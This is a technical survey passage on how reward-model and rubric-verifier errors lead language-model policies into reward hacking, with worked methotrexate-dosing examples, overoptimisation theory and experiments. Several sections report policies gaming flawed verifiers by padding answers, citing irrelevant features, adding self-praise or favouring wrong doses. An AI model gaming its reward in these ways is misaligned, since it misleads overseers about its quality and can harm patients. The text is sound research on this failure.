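Frontier judges scored lowest on chains containing redundant steps or distractors, both of which the trained model handled well. Some open models were far too strict or too lenient. QwQ-32B found 85.7% of the wrong steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones, so training a policy on its verdicts would penalise most of the policy's sound reasoning. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, accepted 96.4% of the correct steps but found only 9.7% of the wrong ones.

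### Judging without knowing the answer

A judge may fail because it compares answers badly or because it does not know which answer is right. Giving it a reference answer helps to distinguish these causes. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave reference answers to DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes its own criteria and a critique before scoring each answer out of ten.

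On a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, the 27-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM chose correctly 59.8% of the time. A conventional reward model with the same base and compatible training data was correct 66.7% of the time. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct answer, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on such tasks rose above 90%. Without that help, it evidently often chose wrongly because it could not work out the answer itself.

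The researchers suggest that the model needs stronger reasoning and that a search engine could help on tasks that require extensive knowledge. In one failure they describe, the model could not reliably apply some of its own criteria, such as one that required real-time data. They say it may also have weighted its criteria badly.

Reference answers also helped models judge legal material. In *LegalRewardBench*, they raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 from 86.9% to 91.8% and that of GPT-5.2 from 80.5% to 88.7%. Qwen3-8B rose from 75.7% to 82.3%, more than it gained from any of the legal training. Longer reasoning made little difference, with Claude Opus 4.7 gaining less than a point and Qwen3-8B losing about one. Many of these errors therefore seem more likely to come from missing legal knowledge than from too little reasoning.

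Drafting was an exception. A reference answer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on drafting from 68.5% to 65.3% and Qwen3-8B's from 70.6% to 69.0%. There are many acceptable ways to write a defence pleading, so one good example may not help a model decide which of two other drafts is better.

### Limits of the scores

Disagreement among experts limits these scores, as it did for the scientists' preferences. Two annotators who independently rechecked 5% of the legal pairs agreed on about 84% of them, excluding ties. On the same assumption about their errors, a perfect reward model would match about 91% of one annotator's labels. It would probably score higher on the benchmark itself, because the benchmark's labels had to pass two checks.

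The ceiling is less clear for medical images. Ding and colleagues report that at least two of their three doctors agreed on every answer in a sample of 84 cases, but when three people choose between two options, at least two always agree.

In the reasoning test, physicians working independently agreed on 84.7% of the steps in a sample of chains that contained errors. The trained model's published detection rates imply that it matched the final labels on about 88% of such steps. A higher score might mean only that a model had learned patterns specific to the labelling procedure.

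Test designers often remove disputed cases, which makes the labels more reliable and the test easier. The two family doctors chose the same winner in only 136 of 326 pairs, so Qwen3-32B's 85.7% does not measure its accuracy on the other 190. In the reasoning test, a physician's correction counted only if at least two of three language models supported it. Zheng and colleagues dropped 1,600 of their 14,982 candidate cases for failing this vote. Some of those physicians were surely mistaken, but the rule also removes errors that physicians can recognise but language models miss. *LegalRewardBench* has a similar bias, since it excludes every pair on which the annotator disagreed with the automatic ranking.

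The test pairs may also differ from the policy's own outputs, as Razin and colleagues warn. The legal answers came from models with 3 billion to a trillion parameters, and strong models wrote more of the winning answers. A reward model could therefore gain accuracy by recognising a strong model's style. During training, the reward model must usually rank several outputs from one policy, which share a style and may differ in a single detail.

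A small experiment suggests that rankings on *LegalRewardBench* carry over to selecting answers on other legal benchmarks. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 100 questions from two such benchmarks, and each of ten reward models and judges picked the one it rated highest. Ranking them by the quality of their chosen answers gave almost the same order as *LegalRewardBench*, with a rank correlation of 0.98. However, the differences in quality were small. The average score was 51.0 without selection and 54.3 with the best judge.

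The medical reasoning model did worse at a similar task. Zheng and colleagues used it to choose among 64 answers to each question in two sets of medical exam questions, with three policies. In five of the six combinations of policy and question set, the answer it ranked highest was correct less often than the policy's most common answer. Weighting the votes by its scores worked better, but improved on an unweighted vote by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

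## How does a reward error change what the model writes?

A reward model's error affects users only if training makes the misjudged outputs more common. A single formula relates this effect to the size of the error, how often the starting policy produces such outputs, and β, the weight of the KL penalty.

### The best policy under the training objective

For one prompt, the training objective is a sum over all possible outputs y:

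Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

As before, π is the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy and r the proxy reward. To find the policy that maximises this sum, multiply each starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Solving for the score gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. With this in place of r(y), the objective simplifies to

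β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Real training moves towards this optimum in small steps and may stop well short of it.

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z and shows that the ratio of their probabilities is their starting ratio multiplied by exp(score difference/β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this result to explain reward hacking. The effect of a given scoring error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, that is, as β falls. If a reward model wrongly scores a worse output 0.1 above a better one, the worse output's probability relative to the better one's is multiplied by 1.1 at β = 1, by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 148 at β = 0.02.

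### What happens to the methotrexate answers

Take a starting policy that rarely gets the methotrexate schedule wrong. It gives the correct answer 20% of the time, the vague answer 78% and the wrong dose 2%. Their gold rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the wrong dose 1.1. The formula then leads to these policies:

| β | Correct | Vague | Wrong dose | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gold reward with a perfect reward model |
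|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 78% | 2% | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 29% | 68% | 3% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 31% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 2% | 21% | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 58% | under 0.1% | 42% | 1.04 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 6% | under 0.1% | 94% | 1.09 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

At first, training mostly replaces vague answers with correct ones. The reward model ranks these two properly, so gold reward rises. By β = 0.1 hardly any vague answers remain. Proxy reward can then rise further only if the wrong dose replaces correct answers, and gold reward collapses as this happens. This is overoptimisation, caused by one misjudged answer. The gap between the last two columns is the policy regret, the gold reward lost by training on the proxy.

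Ranking accuracy does little to reveal this. When the starting policy writes two different answers to the question, one is correct and the other is vague in 89% of pairs. The reward model ranks all of these pairs correctly and all the others wrongly, so its accuracy is 89%, which is higher than any judge's score on the Chinese legal pairs.

Average gold reward can also hide the danger. At β = 0.1 it is close to its peak, yet the policy recommends daily methotrexate in a fifth of its answers, ten times as often as before training. A gold reward of 0 is also lenient for an answer that could kill. If such answers scored −10 instead, training would lower average gold reward from 0.39 to 0.31 even at β = 1, the lightest training in the table, and to −1.3 at β = 0.1, while the reward model's ranking accuracy would still be 89%.

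### Errors at the top of the scale

The example suggests that errors matter most among the outputs with the highest scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, proved a theorem along these lines. It has three assumptions:

1. The gold rewards of the starting policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an output with a gold reward of 0.9 is better than 90% of the others.
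2. The proxy reward depends only on the gold reward, through some function f.
3. The proxy rewards are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the reward model can put outputs in the wrong order but cannot change the overall distribution of scores.

Under these assumptions, the average gold reward of the optimal policy is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / [β · (exp(1/β) − 1)].

In this formula, u is a proxy score and f⁻¹(u) is the gold reward of the outputs with that score. The result is an average of gold rewards, with weights that grow exponentially with the proxy score. At β = 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of outputs gets 63% of the weight, and the bottom half gets less than 1%. The KL divergence from the starting policy depends on β but not on f, so at a given β a good reward model and a bad one move the policy equally far, and only the gold reward differs.

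Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that ranking the best outputs correctly is enough to guide training. They considered reward models that reverse the order of the best or worst outputs and rank the rest correctly. Putting errors of this kind into the formula gives the following gold rewards, compared with 0.50 before training:

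| Outputs ranked in reverse order | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worst half | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Best half | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Worst 90% | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Best 10% | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

When the errors affect equal shares of the outputs, the results agree with the theorem. Reversing the worst half barely lowers gold reward, while reversing the best half eventually returns it to its starting value. The last two rows, which compare unequal shares, are less clear-cut. Reversing only the best 10% does little damage because it replaces excellent outputs with very good ones, and gold reward never ends up below 0.9 however low β goes. Reversing the other 90% is worse until β drops to about 0.03. A mistake near the top therefore does more harm when it gives a bad output a high score than when it confuses two good ones.

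The assumption that proxy reward depends only on gold reward also excludes a common kind of error, in which the reward model gives different scores to two equally good outputs. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the reward model gave a higher score to the longer of two equally false statements.

The formula can account for such errors if f⁻¹(u) is redefined as the average gold reward of all outputs that score u. The result then depends on the average quality of the outputs with the highest proxy scores. A reward model could rank all the best outputs correctly relative to one another and still fail because it scores a fluent wrong answer above them.

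Errors among equally good outputs cause a second problem, which the theorem does not cover. Suppose that half of the starting policy's outputs are good (gold reward 1) and half are bad (gold reward 0). Independently of this, half are ornate and half are plain. Training with a perfect reward model can raise the share of good outputs to 88% at a KL divergence of 0.33 from the starting policy. If the reward model instead gives the same bonus for being ornate as for being good, half of the divergence comes from making the outputs more ornate, and the share of good outputs reaches only 78% at the same total divergence. This happens even though the reward model never scores a bad output above a good one of the same style.

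The first assumption, that gold rewards are spread evenly, also has a practical drawback. It amounts to measuring quality by rank, which leaves out how much worse a dangerous answer is than a vague one.

Reward models may be least accurate where the theorem puts the most weight. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone ranked 66.2% of pairs correctly when a weak model had written both answers, but only 40.3% when a stronger model had. Ties counted as errors, and two strong answers can meet the same criteria, so the lower figure does not mean that the rubrics usually preferred the worse answer. But a tie still provides no training signal in favour of the better answer. Refining the rubrics improved the results, as a later section describes.

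### Why a low average error is not enough

Test pairs may already differ from the policy's own outputs, and training can increase the difference. As Liu, Shi and Sun point out, the trained policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data.

How far the error can grow depends on how much more often the new policy writes each output. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the reward model on the starting policy's outputs. Let C, the *coverage coefficient*, be the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, the average size of the error on the new policy's outputs is at most

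√(C · ε²).

In the methotrexate example, the reward model is wrong by 1.1 on 2% of the starting policy's outputs, so ε² is 0.02 × 1.1², or 0.0242. A policy that always gives the wrong dose has a coverage coefficient of 1/0.02, or 50. The bound is √(50 × 0.0242), or 1.1, which equals the reward model's error on every answer this policy gives.

A cleverer way of using the reward model cannot always avoid the loss. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied methods that draw outputs from the starting policy, see their scores and choose one to return. They proved that for every such method there is a task on which it falls short of some better policy by at least

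¼ · √(C · ε²),

where C can be any value from 16 up to the largest that the starting policy allows. Suppose the ideal answer has a starting probability of 1%, so that a policy which always gives it has a coverage coefficient of 100. If the reward model's typical error is 0.1, the guaranteed shortfall on the worst task is 0.25. This is a worst case, and another reward model with the same average error might do no harm at all. The average error alone cannot tell a developer which kind of reward model they have.

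The KL penalty limits this growth only weakly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is too weak to keep a policy away from outputs that the preference data do not cover, because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. If the chance of the wrong dose rises from 2% to 100%, the KL divergence is only 3.9, but the coverage coefficient is 50. For an output that starts at one in a million, the figures are 13.8 and one million. The risk from reward errors can therefore grow much faster than the penalty.

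Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness, with n in place of β. In the methotrexate example, the user receives the wrong dose whenever it appears among the n samples, because it has the highest score. Average gold reward rises from 0.59 with one sample to 0.74 with four and 0.78 with eight, but falls to 0.36 with 50 and 0.13 with 100.

The bound that Huang, Block and colleagues derived for best-of-n has the same form. One part of the possible loss shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good output. But the sample is also more likely to include an output that the reward model overrates, so the other part grows in proportion to √(n · ε²). They also constructed tasks on which this second kind of loss occurs.

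In these results, error is the distance between proxy and gold scores, but preference labels record only which output is better. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measure how often the reward model and the gold reward disagree about which of two outputs from the starting policy is better. The methotrexate reward model looks even better by this measure, with only 4% disagreement, because two samples often contain the same answer, which counts as agreement.

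Sriraman and Block show that a low rate of disagreement does not guarantee a small loss of average gold reward. The disagreement rate, like ranking accuracy, counts every error equally, however serious.

Their results are more favourable if the aim is a high *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the chosen output beats one from the starting policy. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n does about as well as any method can on this measure, although too large an n still leads to reward hacking. Win rate suits a general assistant whose answers differ mainly in how much people like them. It suits medicine less well because it ignores how bad a losing answer is, so an unhelpful answer and a lethal one would have the same win rate if either came last.

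If the reward model is accurate on every output, and not just on average, there is a limit to how much training on it can lose. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning from existing policies, uses the fact that if two rewards never differ by more than some amount, swapping one for the other changes any policy's value by at most that amount. Measured by the gold reward, the proxy's best policy is therefore worse than the gold reward's best policy by at most twice the largest error, because the proxy can misjudge each of the two policies by up to that error.

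This condition is hard to check because nobody can test every output. *PoEM* warns that a rare response with a large error can be missing from the test data and still dominate the result. Suppose the wrong dose had a starting probability of one in 10,000 instead of one in 50. The reward model's ranking accuracy would be 99.9%, and a test on 100 outputs would miss the problem 99% of the time. The optimal policy would give the wrong dose in 7% of its answers at β = 0.02 and in 92% at β = 0.01.

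### Errors with no upper limit

No score in the methotrexate example exceeds 1.1. But many reward models return scores with no fixed maximum, and the result then depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal distribution, that probability falls at least exponentially fast.

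Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an average score as high as one likes at a KL divergence as small as one likes. To construct it, choose a very high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t. Because these outputs score at least t, they add about c to the average. If P is the starting probability of exceeding t, the divergence is at most

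(c/t) · log[(c/t)/P].

With c = 10 and a heavy tail, P = 1/t³, the divergence is at most 0.16 for a threshold of 1,000 and 0.0003 for a threshold of a million. With a light tail, P = exp(−t), and the same c, the divergence is about 10 for both thresholds. A light tail makes extreme scores so rare that raising their probability always carries a substantial penalty.

The new policy writes almost the same outputs as the starting policy, except for a tiny share with enormous scores. If those scores come from reward errors, average gold reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist but don't show that training will find them. Other policies with higher divergence can also score highly, and some may be much better.

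They also proved that gold reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if the errors are light-tailed, their size is unrelated to output quality, and quality has no upper limit. In practice, it is hard to keep errors unrelated to quality. For example, a preference for fluent answers can produce larger errors on wrong answers than on correct ones.

One of their counterexamples shows why this condition matters. In it, gold reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores outputs perfectly if their gold reward is above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre outputs in between, it adds a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An excellent output can score 10 only if its gold reward is 10, which is almost impossible. A mediocre output needs an error of 9 to 11, which is also rare but vastly more likely. Nearly all the outputs with very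 high scores are therefore mediocre, and selecting for still higher scores never raises the average gold reward above 1. This happens even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

A reward with a fixed maximum, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1, cannot have a heavy tail, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. The scores in the methotrexate example were also bounded, but the wrong dose still came to dominate the model's answers. A bounded reward ensures only that a policy very close to its starting point cannot gain much proxy reward.

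The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha, a general reward model, were roughly normal on 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model. The highest-scoring token sequence the researchers found in a separate search scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs. It was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and produce a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the test involved older, general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence about reward models trained on a few hundred medical or legal examples.

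Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on scores from a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. In some runs they created heavy tails artificially by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This leaves every ranking unchanged, so the reward model's ranking accuracy stays the same. With the usual KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed in these runs.

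The collapse may be due partly to the penalty becoming too small relative to the rewards for the highest-scoring outputs, and not only to the tails. Raising scores to the eighth power turns scores of 2 and 3 into 256 and 6,561, while β stayed at 1. Either way, two reward models with identical rankings led to very different policies.

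## When does training exploit reward errors?

Training may never reach the optimum that these formulas describe, so only experiments can show whether a policy exploits a reward model's errors during training. Each experiment needs a stand-in for the gold reward, and the reliability of its conclusions depends on how accurate that stand-in is.

### A reward model as the gold standard

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model because human labels would have cost too much. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the policy's outputs with the gold model.

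If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the average gain in gold reward roughly followed one of two curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α reflects the initial rise and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

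Larger reward models had a smaller β, so gold reward peaked later and higher. A larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

More preference data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Many expert datasets would fall below that threshold. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons did.

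The design measures only what a policy loses when its reward model imitates a judge imperfectly. It treats the judge as correct by definition, so the curves leave out mistakes that most annotators share.

### How much optimisation the data can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula for how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller.

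The argument assumes that gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Raising the mean by Δ without changing the spread produces a KL divergence of Δ²/(2σ²), so a policy limited to a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The amount of data also limits the gain, because M comparisons provide information about at most 2M outputs. If only a share p of these are possible answers to the current prompt, the policy is choosing the best of about 2pM candidates. The best of that many draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. The exact bound uses 1 + 2pM inside the logarithm.

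This second ceiling rises very slowly with more data. Going from 500 to 5,000 comparisons raises it by 15% if every compared output is relevant to every prompt, and by 39% if one in a hundred is. Under the same formula, the KL budget K should grow in line with log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies adding only 2.3 nats. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks overoptimisation.

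To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach. For the smallest proxy size, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results at this size hardly distinguish the two curves, but the square-root curve fit better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when the researchers added random noise that changed a third of the labels.

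The curve is smooth, with no sign of the earlier threshold at 2,000 comparisons, perhaps because reward models now start from much better language models. Some of the benefit credited to extra comparisons may come from more varied prompts, since the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The team tested best-of-n and an approximation to the optimal policy from the previous section, but did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human labels. The added noise was also random, unlike the mistakes that most annotators share.

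### Weak and strong verifiers in medicine and science

In specialised domains, the reward now often comes from a rubric and a verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. Within each domain, the runs differed only in the verifier.

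A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any difference between the verifier's score and the panel's therefore comes from how they apply the rubrics.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and asked how many of them the panel rejected. For each criterion, let w be its weight. Let N be 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and J be 1 if all three panel models reject it. Otherwise N and J are 0. Then

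exploitation rate = Σ(w · N · J) / Σ(w · N).

Suppose the verifier newly credits a methotrexate answer with stating the weekly schedule (5 points) and naming signs of toxicity (3 points). If the whole panel rejects only the toxicity credit, the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Criteria that split the panel do not count as exploited, so the measure tends to underestimate exploitation.

| Domain and verifier | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
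|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rates start well above the shares in the third column partly because the third column covers all criteria, and the untrained policy did not meet most of them. The rise under the weak verifier is more informative, but it does not prove by itself that exploitation grew, since a small, steady number of false credits would make up a growing share of new credits once real improvement slowed. But the panel's scores show that quality also slipped. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising.

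HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, showed the same pattern with a different grader. Under the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar peak near step 240 on the harder part of HealthBench, while the training judge's score kept rising. The policy trained with the weak verifier still finished well above its starting score, and stopping at step 200 would have preserved the full gain.

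Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak verifier with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These earned higher rewards from the panel, but at all three sizes, including the original, the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that a larger policy overoptimised about as much as a smaller one.

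### What the verifiers wrongly credited

Across the four runs, the verifier wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. In 36.0% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a methotrexate answer might name the signs of toxicity without telling the patient to seek help. In another 34.6%, the verifier credited something the answer never stated. It might, for instance, treat "follow the label" as a statement of the weekly schedule. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related claim or a mere mention of the topic, such as "take it regularly" in place of "once a week".

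The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors are inherent in checking rubrics rather than specific to one model. Language models wrote and sorted the descriptions of the errors, so the exact proportions are less reliable than the difference in volume.

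Loose matching has also caused problems when training models for diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the verifier favoured vague diagnoses that fitted many diseases, and that policies learned to append rare diseases to every case.

### How the panel compares with human experts

The panel is itself a proxy. To check it, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model with medical and science experts who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each domain as met or not met. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts:

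| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak verifier) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong verifier) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel, when unanimous in rejecting | 80.5 | 80.3 |

These figures support ranking the weak verifier below the panel, and the researchers note that the panel's scores are within the range of agreement between human graders. But the strong verifier matched the experts as well as the panel did, so the human labels are no reason to favour the panel when the two disagree. Some of the 15–28% exploitation under the strong verifier may therefore be error on the panel's part. The experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to other questions, and nobody checked whether the panel stays as accurate on the long answers that the trained policies wrote.

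### When the rubric is incomplete

Even when the verifier makes no mistakes, a rubric can give the worse answer a higher score, as the short methotrexate rubric did. To look for such cases, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without.

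With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The ratings that they gave without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost ground:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
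| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded what the policy improved at during training. Criteria that require something to appear in the answer, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. The share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

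Longer answers contained more false claims because they contained more claims. As the policy met more of the content criteria, it made more false claims, but the proportion of its claims that were false showed no relationship with those criteria. This suggests that the policy learned to say more rather than to be careless, although that doesn't help a patient who acts on one of the extra false claims.

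The judges' instructions also explain part of the result. Judges had to base the factual score on the number of errors, so a long answer would score lower than a short one with the same error rate. They also had to mark down answers that listed many items and got several wrong. The judging "without a rubric" therefore still used general instructions that penalised padding. Other reasonable instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the starting model.

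The conflict was milder on HealthBench, where criteria about avoiding errors carry 22.5% of the weight. Excluding ties, judges with the physicians' rubrics preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, while judges without them preferred the starting model on 57%. This suggests that missing penalties may cause the problem, but the two rubric sets differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test the explanation by training on rebalanced rubrics.

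Verifier errors and gaps in the rubric both lowered quality. In medicine, overall quality, rated without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The strong verifier cut the decline by more than half in both domains. The remaining decline cannot all be due to the rubric, because the strong verifier still made mistakes. Each setting had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference.

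Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided fallible judges by choosing a task with an exact gold reward. Their policy had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, and a computation could establish exactly which features of the request had mattered. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing irrelevant features never lowered that score, so the policy learned to include them. In one explanation from late in training, it cited eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.871.

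A second verifier, which rewarded relevant features but did not penalise irrelevant ones, led to the same padding. The first verifier caused harm in all ten replication runs, though the size of the harm varied and was within the margin of error in three. Access control differs greatly from medicine, but both rewards gave credit for including things and little or no penalty for excess.

### Which errors training finds first

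A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one known bias at a time. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, from 0 to 1. A second judge checked only for a particular feature, and answers that had it received a bonus of 0.5. The policy was trained on the total, but the researchers could track the rubric score, or clean reward, separately.

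In one study, a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained on medical questions from HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. The biased rewards gave a bonus for set words, friendly phrases, self-praise or a fixed format, and pairing each of these four features with each task set made eight combinations. Hacking began once the bonus had both opened a clear gap between the total reward and the clean reward, which excludes the bonus, and the favoured feature had become common among the top-scoring answers.

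The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight cases. The table compares the onset of exploitation with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did.

| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical, set phrase such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 |
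| Instructions, set words such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions, friendly phrases | not reported | none |
| Medical, fixed format | not reported | none |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tends to occur in good answers, because training then reinforces the feature and answer quality together. This conclusion rests on only six runs, and a simpler factor may contribute, since training can only reinforce what the policy already writes. The researchers suggest that two of the biases led to no hacking because the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the policy to discover in time.

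A smaller bonus delayed hacking but did not prevent it. For the set phrase in medical answers, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3. After onset, the frequency of most of the rewarded features rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly and was probably harder for the model to learn. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

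The most harmful bias was among the slowest to emerge. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The final score was 44.4 with the set phrase and 43.2 with the friendly closing, so hacking removed most of the benefit of training. With self-praise it was 36.1, well below the starting point. This bias emerged only at step 460, so a short trial run could have missed it entirely.

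The clean reward also comes from a language model. Two of the researchers hand-scored answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the clean reward by 0.095 on average. That difference is small compared with a bonus of 0.5, but neither researcher was a clinician.

### What developers can detect during training

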